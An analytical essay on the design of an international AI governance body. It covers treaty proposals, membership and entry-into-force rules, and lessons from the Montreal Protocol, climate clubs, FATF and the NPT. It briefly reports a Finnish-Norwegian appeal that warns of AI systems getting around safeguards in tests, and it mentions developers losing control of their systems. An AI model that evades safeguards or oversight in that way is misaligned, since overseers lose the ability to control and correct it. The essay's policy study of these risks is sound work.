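AI companies and their investors entered the 2026 midterm elections with a great deal of money. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, reported raising about $125 million in 2025. Its main funders are the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Brockman gave as an individual, but his donations seem inconsistent with OpenAI's promise in September to support state laws that strengthen safety. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

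Candidates also had to think about voters. Communities across the country were opposing data centres over electricity demand and costs, and The Jerusalem Post described this opposition as a political challenge for Republicans before the vote. According to Berkowitz, legislators were pressing the House speaker in September to keep the chamber in session and act on AI. Campaign money probably matters most on questions that voters rarely think about, which may well include the details of an inspection treaty.

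Opinion polls are clearer about the pace of AI than about who should control it. Far more Americans think AI is developing too fast than too slowly. A senator could cite that to support a treaty, but a voter who wants AI to slow down may still not want foreign inspectors in American data centres.

### Do companies rival states?

Chesterman argues that plans for global AI governance take too little account of private power. Companies decide what to build, how fast to build it, which safeguards to use and when to release it, and a few of them control most of the necessary computing and expertise. Much of the economy now also depends on their success. He finds the same weakness in the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, in which governments made commitments about their own laws but only "call[ed] on" companies to respect human rights.

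On the other side, he notes that states control markets, infrastructure, important supplies and, in the end, the companies themselves. American export controls have limited who can buy advanced chips, whatever the chipmakers preferred. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue.

Governments can use their power inconsistently, however. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, but kept controls on chips. In 2026 it arranged for officials to examine frontier models before release, but made participation voluntary for the companies.

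The second half of Chesterman's argument is stronger for the two leading AI states. Frontier companies are concentrated in very few countries, which makes the companies powerful but also gives those countries' governments a great deal of control over them. If the United States ratified a treaty that capped training and passed an implementing law, OpenAI could not lawfully exceed the cap in an American data centre. Companies have much more influence earlier, while senators and officials are deciding whether to accept a treaty and what it should say.

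In dealings with most other governments, the companies are the stronger party. Kenya belongs to the network of testing institutes, but it could not make OpenAI delay a model. Even if a hundred such countries joined an authority, they would still need the companies or the US government to cooperate.

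## Choosing the first members and the first powers

The founders of an AI authority must decide which states to invite first and what powers the body should start with. Each choice limits the other, because a government that would join a forum may refuse to join a body that can inspect it. Existing proposals start with every state, a group of allies, the United States and China, middle powers, or a private body that governments would take over later.

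### Every state, with one narrow aim

Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, proposes starting with all major states, along with leading companies and research institutes, in a Global AI Treaty Organisation whose only aim would be to prevent a global catastrophe from AI. The founding text would leave out human rights and other values on which governments differ. Members would oversee the development of very capable AI, agree on basic safety requirements and plan a joint response to AI systems that misbehave. They could add optional protocols on other subjects later. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, also proposes a broad treaty with supporting protocols.

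A body that includes everyone from the start does not later have to persuade outsiders to accept rules they did not help write. Bayer also expects governments to compromise more easily over a danger that seems distant. But American officials do not share even this narrow aim. At the Delhi summit, Kratsios attacked the focus on speculative risks, and his office would probably describe Bayer's catastrophe as one. Overseeing the development of frontier AI is also a substantial duty, because the overseers would need access to unreleased models. If negotiators dropped the oversight to keep everyone in, they would be left with a level 1 body much like the UN Dialogue.

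Bayer does suggest giving such a body some power by requiring companies to register the interfaces through which other software reaches powerful models. Members could then cut off companies or users that broke the rules. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, can enforce its rules in a similar way because a website that loses its address stops working. Registration could limit misuse of models on public sale, but it would not stop a company from training a dangerous model and using it only internally.

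### Allies first, with chips as the reward

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four institutions, most of which build on the one before:

1. National regulators require companies to assess the risks before a frontier training run and, in time, to obtain approval for it.
2. An International AI Agency, which grows out of the network of testing institutes, harmonises the national rules and monitors compliance. It begins by evaluating models and tries out data centre inspections only in its fifth phase.
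3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that comply with the agency's safeguards may import the most advanced chips.
4. The United States, its allies and companies train frontier models in a joint project, which starts with a pilot. Agreements with adversaries come in its last phase.

The plan's two strengths are that it builds on existing laws and institutes and that access to chips gives countries a reason to join. The chip supply is also unusually easy to control. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. He expects the whole plan to take years or decades, and says the case for it would be much weaker if frontier training stopped needing so much compute.

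Politics has since moved away from the plan. Belfield expected the AI summits to develop the agency's safeguards, but they have turned to growth and access. The US government controls much of the chip supply but rejects the kind of agency that would decide who qualifies. At a private lunch with Trump and other leaders during the June 2026 G7 summit, Amodei and Hassabis proposed a US-led alliance to set AI rules. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada was in favour but that nothing binding came of the proposal. China, which Belfield's plan brings in last, would probably see the chip agreement as an extension of American export controls and spend more on its own chips. If that investment succeeded, access to American chips would be a weaker reason to join.

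### The United States and China first

The most detailed plan starts with the two leading AI states. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern by consensus. It would appoint the head of a technical body, pay for that body and be able to veto its decisions. The draft sets these limits on new training runs:

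| Compute used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with exceptions for uses such as medicine |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about three times the maximum. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, because otherwise developers could keep improving their models without exceeding the limits.

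To make the limits verifiable, members would have 120 days to move large groups of AI chips into declared facilities and register them. "Large" means more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold but two years to reach the upper one, so a small hidden cluster would be little use for a banned run. Scher and colleagues think authorities could find groups of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, but might need two years to find the smallest ones.

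If someone suspected a secret site, the council could order an inspection, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both governments all the information the technical body collects, though in practice each would also rely heavily on its own intelligence agencies to check the other.

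The treaty would be voluntary for the two founders but much less so for everyone else. Other members could suggest amendments, but only the council could adopt them, so joining would mean agreeing in advance to whatever the United States and China later decided. A member that left would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb the facilities of any state that appeared to be building superintelligence, even one that had never joined. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the arrangement to a defensive military alliance between former rivals. A state that joined only to avoid being bombed might argue that its consent was void under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

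Starting with two governments simplifies bargaining and covers most, but not all, frontier training. Scher and colleagues expect that without global enforcement, developers elsewhere would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. MIRI replies that a coalition can still succeed without every country if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud computing.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist and that the United States would lose its lead, but they sketch a gradual path to the treaty. Washington and Beijing would first make a joint declaration, which might rule out striking first with AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals. They would then set up secure communication channels, make confidential yearly disclosures and give advance notice of large training runs. After that they would test verification methods, and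 then adopt the treaty's limits. The incident channel of September 2026 belongs to the second stage, but the two governments have not agreed to the disclosures or the advance notice.

### Middle powers first

In September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The appeal warns of AI systems that have recently got around the safeguards in tests, and it suggests a global supervisory regime. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined by the day it appeared (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create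 AI Controls*, 2026).

Seven weeks later, Canada, Finland, France, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), they promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and create a public repository for them. This would be a modest start at level 2. It could work without the American government because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed, but only as long as those companies choose to cooperate.

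Middle powers cannot gain influence by outspending the leaders. Brookings cites an estimate that private AI investment in the United States reached nearly $286 billion in 2025, and expects five American companies to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026. But middle powers control some things the companies need. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes machines used to produce advanced chips, and any group of rich countries could require tests before a company sells a model in their markets. Washington could respond by pressuring members one at a time over trade or defence, and several of them rely on American military protection.

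It is also unclear how much the members want a standing body. In *Canada's AI Playbook*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, explains why his country has chosen domestic capacity, targeted laws and coalitions on particular issues. Such coalitions form quickly but do not easily grow into an authority.

### A privately funded start

The fastest way to start an institution might be with private funding, without governments. In *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Harris and Deb (2024) ask donors for tens of millions of dollars to pay for 50 to 60 experts to work in one place for three years. The experts would help legislators write compatible AI laws and develop a licensing standard that governments could adopt. The UN could then take over the institution.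 The precedent is Ted Turner's gift of $1 billion to UN causes in 1997, when the United States was withholding more than that in dues.

The budget is small for the task. Fifty million dollars over three years would come to about $300,000 a year for each of 55 experts, and that would also have to cover travel and offices. That is enough to hire good lawyers, but AI companies can offer leading researchers far more.

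Lawfare warns that donors greatly influence an organisation's mission. More than 75 per cent of the World Health Organization's annual budget comes from voluntary contributions, which donors can withdraw at any time. Harris and Deb treat the WHO as a success because Gates Foundation money greatly increased what it could do. These views are compatible, but donor influence would be a bigger problem for an AI body whose donors had made their fortunes in technology.

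A private institution could advise willing governments, but it could not demand access to a model. There is also less need for one than there was in 2024, because the UN has since created its scientific panel and the testing institutes have formed their network.

### Keenest first, or everyone at once

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that admitting states in sequence, starting with the most willing, produces deeper cooperation than admitting them all at once. The early members can agree on demanding rules while the reluctant states are still outside, and later members have to accept those rules when they join.

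Suppose five states want companies to test each new model before release, for 10, 9, 4, 3 and 2 weeks respectively. If all five found the body together and decide by majority, no period longer than four weeks will get three votes. If the two states that want the longest tests start alone, they can agree on nine weeks. The other three may join later if membership is valuable enough. If changing the rules takes four votes out of five, these newcomers cannot shorten the tests by themselves. If it takes only a simple majority, they can cut the period to four weeks once all three have joined. Sequential admission therefore works best when membership offers a real benefit and the voting rules protect what the founders agreed.

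Michael Gilligan replied in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that breadth and depth conflict only if all members must adopt the same policy. If duties can differ, the five states can promise 10, 9, 4, 3 and 2 weeks from the start. That gives 28 weeks of testing in total, compared with 20 under a common four-week rule, and the reluctant members do not weaken the promises of the keen ones.

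Gilligan's solution, which lets members take on different commitments, suits testing and reporting, where one country's thorough work is useful even if another does less. It works poorly for a cap on training, because companies could move their largest training runs to the member with the loosest cap. Rivals can accept unequal limits, as the naval powers did in 1922, but they have to negotiate them together.

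Admitting the keenest states first raises another difficulty for AI, because some of the keenest, such as Finland, Norway and Canada, do not train the most capable models. They could build a good testing body, and American companies might cooperate with it to keep their customers there. But a cap that bound only those countries would achieve almost nothing. The best first members therefore depend on what the institution will first have the authority to do. Middle powers can start a level 2 body, but a level 4 body has to start with the United States and China.

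### What should bring the treaty into force

Each of the 44 states named in the nuclear test ban treaty can keep it from entering into force by not ratifying it. The drafters chose states with nuclear reactors, partly to make sure that India, Pakistan and Israel would be bound along with the established nuclear powers. In 2025 the treaty still lacked nine of the 44 ratifications, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which had withdrawn its ratification in 2023. The treaty's preparatory organisation already runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected North Korea's tests, but it cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty is in force.

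The Paris climate agreement could enter into force once it had been joined by 55 parties that together produced at least 55 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. It did so in November 2016, less than a year after its adoption. China accounted for about 20 per cent of the emissions counted and the United States for about 18 per cent, so the two together could not have blocked it if everyone else had joined. The agreement was also easy to accept because each country sets its own target.

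A percentage rule can still give one state a veto if others drop out. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, the protocol could not enter into force without Russia. Russia ratified it in late 2004, a few months after the EU agreed to support Russian entry into the World Trade Organization.

An equivalent rule for AI might read: "This agreement enters into force 30 days after ratification by at least 20 states that together host at least 55 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity." In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found about 75 per cent of the capacity in their dataset in the United States and 15 per cent in China, which leaves 10 per cent for everyone else. A state can block the treaty alone if the rest of the world has less capacity than the rule requires. With these shares, the vetoes would be as follows:

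| Capacity required | Who could block the treaty alone | Could the US and China block it together? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | Nobody | No |
| 20 per cent | Nobody | Yes |
| 55 per cent | The United States | Yes |
| 90 per cent | The United States or China | Yes |

Copying the figure from the Paris Agreement would therefore give the United States a veto and China none, which China would be very unlikely to accept. With a threshold of 20 per cent, either country could bring the treaty into force with enough smaller partners. But if the United States stayed out, the treaty could not take effect without China, just as the Kyoto Protocol could not take effect without Russia after the United States rejected it.

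The shares are estimates, since the dataset covers only a fraction of the world's AI computers. They also depend on whether negotiators count capacity by location or by owner. Counting by owner would probably raise the American share, because American companies own many data centres abroad. If that share rose above 80 per cent, the United States would have a veto even under the 20 per cent rule. The text should also fix the date of measurement, as the Paris agreement did, because new data centres change the shares quickly.

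One treaty could use two thresholds. Incident reporting and testing could begin once 20 states with 5 per cent of capacity had joined, while a cap on training would take effect only at 90 per cent. No member would then have to limit its training before both leading AI states did, and neither of those two could stop the others from starting incident reporting and testing. Another model is the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America. Its full conditions for entry into force took decades to meet, but each country could waive them for itself, and by 1969 the treaty was in force among the first countries that did.

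### What treaties achieve without the great powers

The United States, China and Russia all stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, but it still influenced at least the United States. More than 160 countries joined, and legal trade in the mines almost stopped. The United States has not used them on a large scale since 1991, and in 2014 it gave them up everywhere except the Korean peninsula. But it had already stopped exporting them in 1992, so the treaty was not the only cause. The restraint was also easy to reverse. President Trump relaxed the policy in 2020, and President Biden tightened it again but then sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. Russia has used mines heavily in Ukraine, and in 2025 five treaty members near Russia gave notice that they would leave, including Finland, which now wants a global regime for AI.

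The 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons has changed less. It entered into force in January 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined or reduced its arsenal because of it. Its clearest effect outside its membership is on finance. Some pension funds and banks have cited it when they stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons. The landmine treaty probably achieved more because armies had substitutes for mines, whereas nuclear states see no substitute for their warheads. The US and Chinese governments seem to view frontier AI as more like warheads than mines.

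The International Criminal Court can affect non-members in another way, by prosecuting their citizens for crimes committed in a member state. After it issued a warrant for President Putin in 2023, he stayed away from a summit in South Africa, which is a member. The following year he visited Mongolia, also a member, which did not arrest him. The United States cut military aid to some members that would not promise to protect Americans from the court, and has twice imposed sanctions on court officials. But in 2005 it let the Security Council refer the atrocities in Darfur to the court.

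An AI authority without the United States could use its members' territory in a similar way, by requiring tests of any model that a company sells there. American companies would have to comply or lose their customers there. The US government might well retaliate, as it did against the court. The tests would not cover a model that a company trained in the United States and used only for its own research.

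## Drawing in the states that stay out

No matter which states establish an AI authority, most others will begin outside it, and some will be better off staying out. The founders can make joining more attractive relative to staying out by offering members something that outsiders cannot get, or by making it worse to stay out.

### Why the seventh state joins

In the ten-state case, restraint costs a state 5 units and gives every state 2, so a state that joins is 3 worse off than if it had stayed out. Suppose that each member now also receives 0.5 units for every member, itself included. This club benefit could be a shared pool of computing power that grows as states join. If members restrain themselves as soon as they join, a state's choice depends on how many others are already in:

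| Members already in | Payoff outside | Payoff after joining | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 12 | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 18 | 20 | 2 |

The first five states lose by joining, the sixth breaks even and the seventh gains. The gain keeps growing, so the last three join as well and all ten get 20 each. No state then leaves, because it would get only 18 if it did.

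Economists call this a tipping point. Reaching it is hard because a state that joins alone loses 2.5, so a treaty with no members is also stable. One solution is to compensate the first five states, whose losses on joining add up to 7.5. Another is for the treaty to impose duties only once seven states have ratified it. A state then risks nothing by ratifying early, and the seventh ratification raises every member's payoff from 0 to 12.5. Seven is also the smallest group in which each member does better by staying, even if the others would keep the treaty going without it.

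Penalties work in much the same way. If each outsider loses 0.5 for every member, and members get no special benefit, the seventh state to join breaks even and the eighth gains. Once every state has joined, members no longer have to impose the penalty because no outsiders remain, whereas they would have to keep supplying a benefit.

### The Montreal Protocol

The treaty that protects the ozone layer combined a participation threshold, penalties and payments. Its first version, agreed in 1987, required a 50 per cent cut by the end of the century in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. It could take effect only once at least 11 states, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it, so most of the market was covered before any state had to comply.

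Under Article 4 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol*, as later amended, members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to non-members starting in 1993. They also agreed to list products containing these chemicals and to stop importing those products from non-members. A country that stayed out would gradually lose suppliers and customers. But members could exempt a non-member that obeyed the limits and reported its data, so a country could avoid the trade bans without joining.

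In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) describe the protocol as a tipping treaty, with the threshold set so that, once it was reached, the trade ban would make joining worthwhile for everyone else. They cite Wagner's *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (2016), which used ratification dates to estimate how governments influenced one another. In their summary, early ratifications caused later ones because of the trade ban.

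The trade ban was not enough to bring in some poorer countries. They could delay their cuts for ten years, but they objected to paying for a problem that industrialised countries, with more than 80 per cent of consumption, had mostly caused. Their own consumption was growing fast. At a meeting in London in June 1990, the richer countries agreed to a fund to help with the costs. It began with $160 million for three years, and would receive another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The richer countries also promised easier access to substitutes for CFCs but rejected compulsory licensing, a decision that protected companies such as DuPont.

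### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont, an American chemical company, was the world's largest CFC producer. It resisted regulation for about a decade after two chemists linked CFCs to ozone loss in 1974. In September 1986 it endorsed international limits, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

DuPont later told Congress that it had been responding to "rapid advances in the science". This was at least partly true in 1988. A DuPont scientist sat on the panel that found ozone loss over the northern hemisphere, and management agreed to the phase-out within a week of the panel's report.

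Critics say DuPont acted for profit. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* accuses the company of trying to control the market for substitutes, and Smith (1998) concludes that it mainly aimed to create value for shareholders. CFCs had earned little since the 1970s, when American demand for aerosols fell and left producers with too much capacity. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, but customers would not pay that unless governments banned CFCs.

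Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, add the threat of regulation at home. After British scientists discovered the ozone hole in 1985, American officials said that only an immediate 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine building up in the atmosphere. DuPont's environmental manager for CFCs thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. Rules that applied only in the United States would have helped foreign rivals. By one estimate, American producers had already lost 20 per cent of the world market because of earlier American limits on aerosols. Some observers also mention expiring patents, but company officials denied that these had any influence.

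Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, emphasises DuPont's technological strength. The company had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, revived the research in 1986, before governments had agreed the treaty, and spent over $45 million in 1989 alone. Governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so what they could require depended largely on what the companies could make.

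The timing suggests that the threat of regulation set off DuPont's change of position in 1986. The company already knew that CFCs were unprofitable and that substitutes existed, yet it had stopped funding research into substitutes when political pressure eased in the early 1980s. The strongest evidence linking chlorine to the ozone hole came only after governments signed the protocol. But science played some part in 1986, because DuPont's modelling showed that growing production would deplete the ozone layer. The hope of profit helps explain why the company then supported a global treaty instead of continuing to fight regulation.

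DuPont did not get everything it wanted. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for DuPont's new chemicals, and Congress taxed the company's windfall profits and restricted some of the substitutes.

### What AI lacks

A handful of large companies dominate frontier AI, as was true of the CFC business. This similarity is useful, but most other parts of the comparison are discouraging.

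The biggest difference between frontier AI and refrigerator coolants is that frontier AI has no safer substitute. A refrigerator maker could pay several times as much for a replacement coolant and barely change the price of the refrigerator, but a company or army that gave up frontier AI would lose its capabilities. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find no clear case in which great powers limited the development of an important military technology without a replacement ready.

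No AI company is in DuPont's position either. A cap on training might protect the leading companies from competition, but it would not create a new market for them. AI also has no equivalent of the ozone hole, which frightened the public and gave governments a single measurement to watch for signs of recovery.

Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that the protocol would be a good model even for climate change, where the costs of action are concentrated and the benefits widely spread. A training cap would have the same problem, because its costs would fall mainly on a few companies and two states.

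### How large a penalty would have to be

In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) calculated what it would take to get countries to join a climate agreement. In his model, members of a club commit to a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions and charge the same tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and tested four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10 per cent.

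With no tariff, no region joined. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of 2 per cent or more brought in every region. At $50, a 5 per cent tariff achieved over 90 per cent of the possible gains. At $100, even the highest tariff did not bring in every region, and moderate tariffs achieved less than they did at $50, because most countries preferred to pay the penalty.

In one example, every other rich country has joined at a price of $25. The United States is then $8.2 billion a year better off outside if there is no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off inside if members charge outsiders a 4 per cent tariff. Of this $52.3 billion difference, $15.6 billion comes from avoiding members' tariffs and $36.7 billion from charging tariffs to the remaining outsiders.

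A penalty that persuades many countries to join an AI club that requires model testing might not persuade them to accept a training cap, because the cap demands more of them. In Nordhaus's model, tariffs also benefit the countries that impose them. Refusing to sell chips, however, costs the seller money. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. A club of chip exporters would constantly be tempted to allow similar sales.

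Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and warned that linking climate policy to trade could endanger the open trading system. Barrett and Dannenberg reply that a promise not to retaliate is not credible, because a country that faces tariffs gains by imposing its own. In their model of identical countries, retaliation can make penalties useless. Even where penalties can still work, a country gains by joining only if more than half of the others have joined.

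### Students in a trade war

In *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2022) tested two ways of introducing such penalties. According to their 2019 working paper, 600 students in Germany played a game in groups of five for 25 rounds, choosing each round whether to contribute to a common good. A group could also link contributions to trade, so that contributors and non-contributors imposed tariffs on each other.

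In one version, a single vote linked the two, and everyone could still choose whether to contribute. In another, linking required three or four votes out of five, and those who voted for it then had to contribute. When the gains from trade were small and the other four members of a linked group contributed, a student earned 14 tokens by contributing and 13 by refusing. If one of those four refused, the student earned 11 by contributing and 12 by refusing, so one refusal could lead the others to refuse too.

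Under these payoffs, all 20 groups that could link by a single vote did so, but fewer than half cooperated successfully. Under the rule that required a large majority and commitment, 15 of 20 groups linked and succeeded, though only eight did so at the first opportunity. When gains from trade were larger, linking by a single vote was safer, and 15 of the 19 groups that tried it succeeded. A majority vote without commitment worked no better than a single vote.

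Real states are much less equal than these students, and the United States can do far more damage with a tariff than Norway can. Still, the experiment gives reason not to rely on one country's penalties. If the United States alone attached safety conditions to chip exports, other governments would not know how many countries would comply. A treaty could remove that doubt by requiring members to accept both the safety rules and the trade limits once enough states had ratified it.

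### Blacklists without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has spread rules against money laundering without making them legally binding. The G7 countries set it up in 1989, and it has about 40 members, including the United States and China. Its recommendations cover matters such as how banks identify their customers. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to the recommendations, most through regional bodies. Teams of officials from other countries assess whether each government keeps its commitment.

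In June 2000 the FATF published a list of 15 uncooperative countries and territories, including Russia and Israel. Russia changed its laws, left the list in 2002 and joined the FATF the next year. By 2006 the list, which had named 23 places in all, was empty. The FATF now uses a "grey list" for countries that are working on their failings and a blacklist for the worst cases. In 2025 the blacklist contained only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

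The FATF cannot fine anyone. Julia Morse, a political scientist, argues that much of the pressure on listed countries comes from banks, which treat them as riskier and make business with them slower and more expensive. Two economists at the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimated in 2021 that going on the grey list reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP.

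But many governments have adopted the rules without enforcing them well. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as clients and asked thousands of firms to set up anonymous companies. Firms in tax havens followed the identification rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. FATF assessors also criticised American rules on company ownership in 2016, but the FATF has never listed the United States. Banks can hardly avoid the dollar, so a listing might have had little effect.

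An AI body could copy the published assessments at level 2, without a treaty. But the pressure would be weaker, because companies can do business in a country without trusting its AI regulator.

### Technology in return for restraint

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections, which later became more demanding. In return, they received a recognised right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of help with it. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep theirs, but they promised to negotiate on disarmament in good faith. Almost every country has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

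It is hard to say how much the offer of civilian nuclear technology did to draw states into the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many members had no prospect of building a bomb, and others, such as Japan and West Germany, relied on American protection. Pressure also mattered, and South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 while the United States and Canada were threatening to hold up reactor sales.

The members also weakened their own club benefit in 2008, when the countries that export nuclear technology agreed to trade with India, although it had tested bombs and still refused to join. Many members have also been disappointed by the five nuclear states' promise on disarmament, because it has no deadline and the five still have thousands of warheads.

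### Chips, models and markets

Advanced chips would be the AI equivalent of nuclear technology. Withholding software or data would work less well, because both are easy to copy, share and steal, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note. A country without its own chip industry would lose a great deal if exporters refused to supply it.

The exporters would have to offer chips to every country that complied and to no others. American policy has been less consistent. The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 divided chip buyers into three groups, letting close allies buy freely and limiting sales to most other countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May and agreed that same month to large chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A government that can get chips through a trade deal has little reason to accept safety inspections in exchange for them.

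Access to models is a weaker inducement, because a company can cut off users of its online service but cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Access to markets might work better. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify each country's AI regulation instead of individual companies or models. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. A country might have to adopt both rules to be certified, so the penalties would spread along with the standards.

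In aviation, the American regulator rates other countries' oversight of their airlines. It downgraded Mexico in 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until Mexico regained its rating in 2023.

Certifying regulators would keep foreign inspectors out of most companies, which would make membership easier to accept. But the ban would be harder to enforce than one on aeroplanes, which customs officers can identify, because almost any product might soon involve AI in its design or manufacture. Members would probably have to limit the ban to AI services and a short list of goods. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so a government could keep its most dangerous projects in the military.

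Emery-Xu and colleagues argue for a non-proliferation model for AI. They think only non-proliferation combined with norms of use has a strong precedent as a multilateral approach to powerful military technology. The states that already have the most advanced AI would stop it from spreading and agree on how to use it. The model would appeal to these states because they would keep what they have. It might also be easier to verify than a worldwide cap, since the most intrusive inspections would fall on other countries, as the IAEA's mostly do.

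AI would be harder to contain than nuclear weapons, however, because ordinary people use it every day and can carry it on ordinary devices. Non-proliferation would also do little to restrain the race between the United States and China. That may be acceptable if the main danger is that terrorists or small states might misuse AI, but if the main danger is that a leading developer might lose control of its own system, non-proliferation would leave the developers most likely to cause the accident unrestrained. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too early to say whether non-proliferation, verified limits or an international monopoly is the most feasible approach.

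### Who could press the United States or China

The European Union tried to press China and the United States in 2012, when it required airlines to pay for the emissions of every flight to or from its airports. China forbade its airlines to take part without permission and held up orders for Airbus planes. Congress passed a law that let the government keep American airlines out of the scheme. That November, the EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents. The attempt may still have helped bring about the weaker global scheme that governments agreed on in 2016.

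Middle powers would probably face similar retaliation if they closed their markets to untested American and Chinese models. So would the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea if they withheld chips or chipmaking equipment.

The United States and China can each put more pressure on the other than any other country can. American controls on chip exports have slowed Chinese companies. In October 2025 China announced wide restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. Within weeks the two governments agreed to a truce in which China suspended those restrictions for a year and the United States suspended a recent expansion of its own export controls. So far, though, they have used this leverage to bargain over trade and technology, not to demand limits on AI.

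Consent given under pressure can still be valid in law, but the pressure can make it meaningless in practice. Suppose nine of the ten states have joined the treaty and each imposes a penalty of 1 on the last. If that state is a free rider that values the others' restraint, it gets 9 if it stays out and 15 if it joins. It joins under pressure, but it is still much better off than the 0 it would have had if the treaty had never existed.

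Now suppose that the last state sees no danger and gains nothing from anyone's restraint. It loses 5 by joining and 9 by staying out, so it joins to avoid the larger loss, though it would have been better off with no treaty. Gruber describes this situation, in which the agreement is voluntary in little more than the sense that the state's signature is valid.

The founders may not be able to tell whether a state is free riding or sincerely sees no danger. A free rider has good reason to claim that it sees none, and American officials who dismiss speculative risks may well mean it. If the founders guess wrong, they will have a member that looks for ways around the rules and needs closer inspection than the others. If that member is the United States or China, it may also be strong enough to leave.

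## Moving from voluntary promises to binding rules

A government that would refuse inspections today might still join a body that only collects reports. Many plans for an AI authority rely on such a body growing stronger later. Some institutions have grown stronger, but others have stayed weak for fifty years, and climate policy has moved from binding targets back to voluntary ones.

### What can make an institution stronger

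Shared technical facts can remove one source of disagreement. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer mainly committed its members to research, as Finke notes, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Joint tests might have a similar effect if American and Chinese experts found the same dangerous ability in the same AI model. But facts about AI are harder to establish. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that a nuclear inspector can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people who run them, whereas an inspector judging what an AI system can do needs comparable ability.

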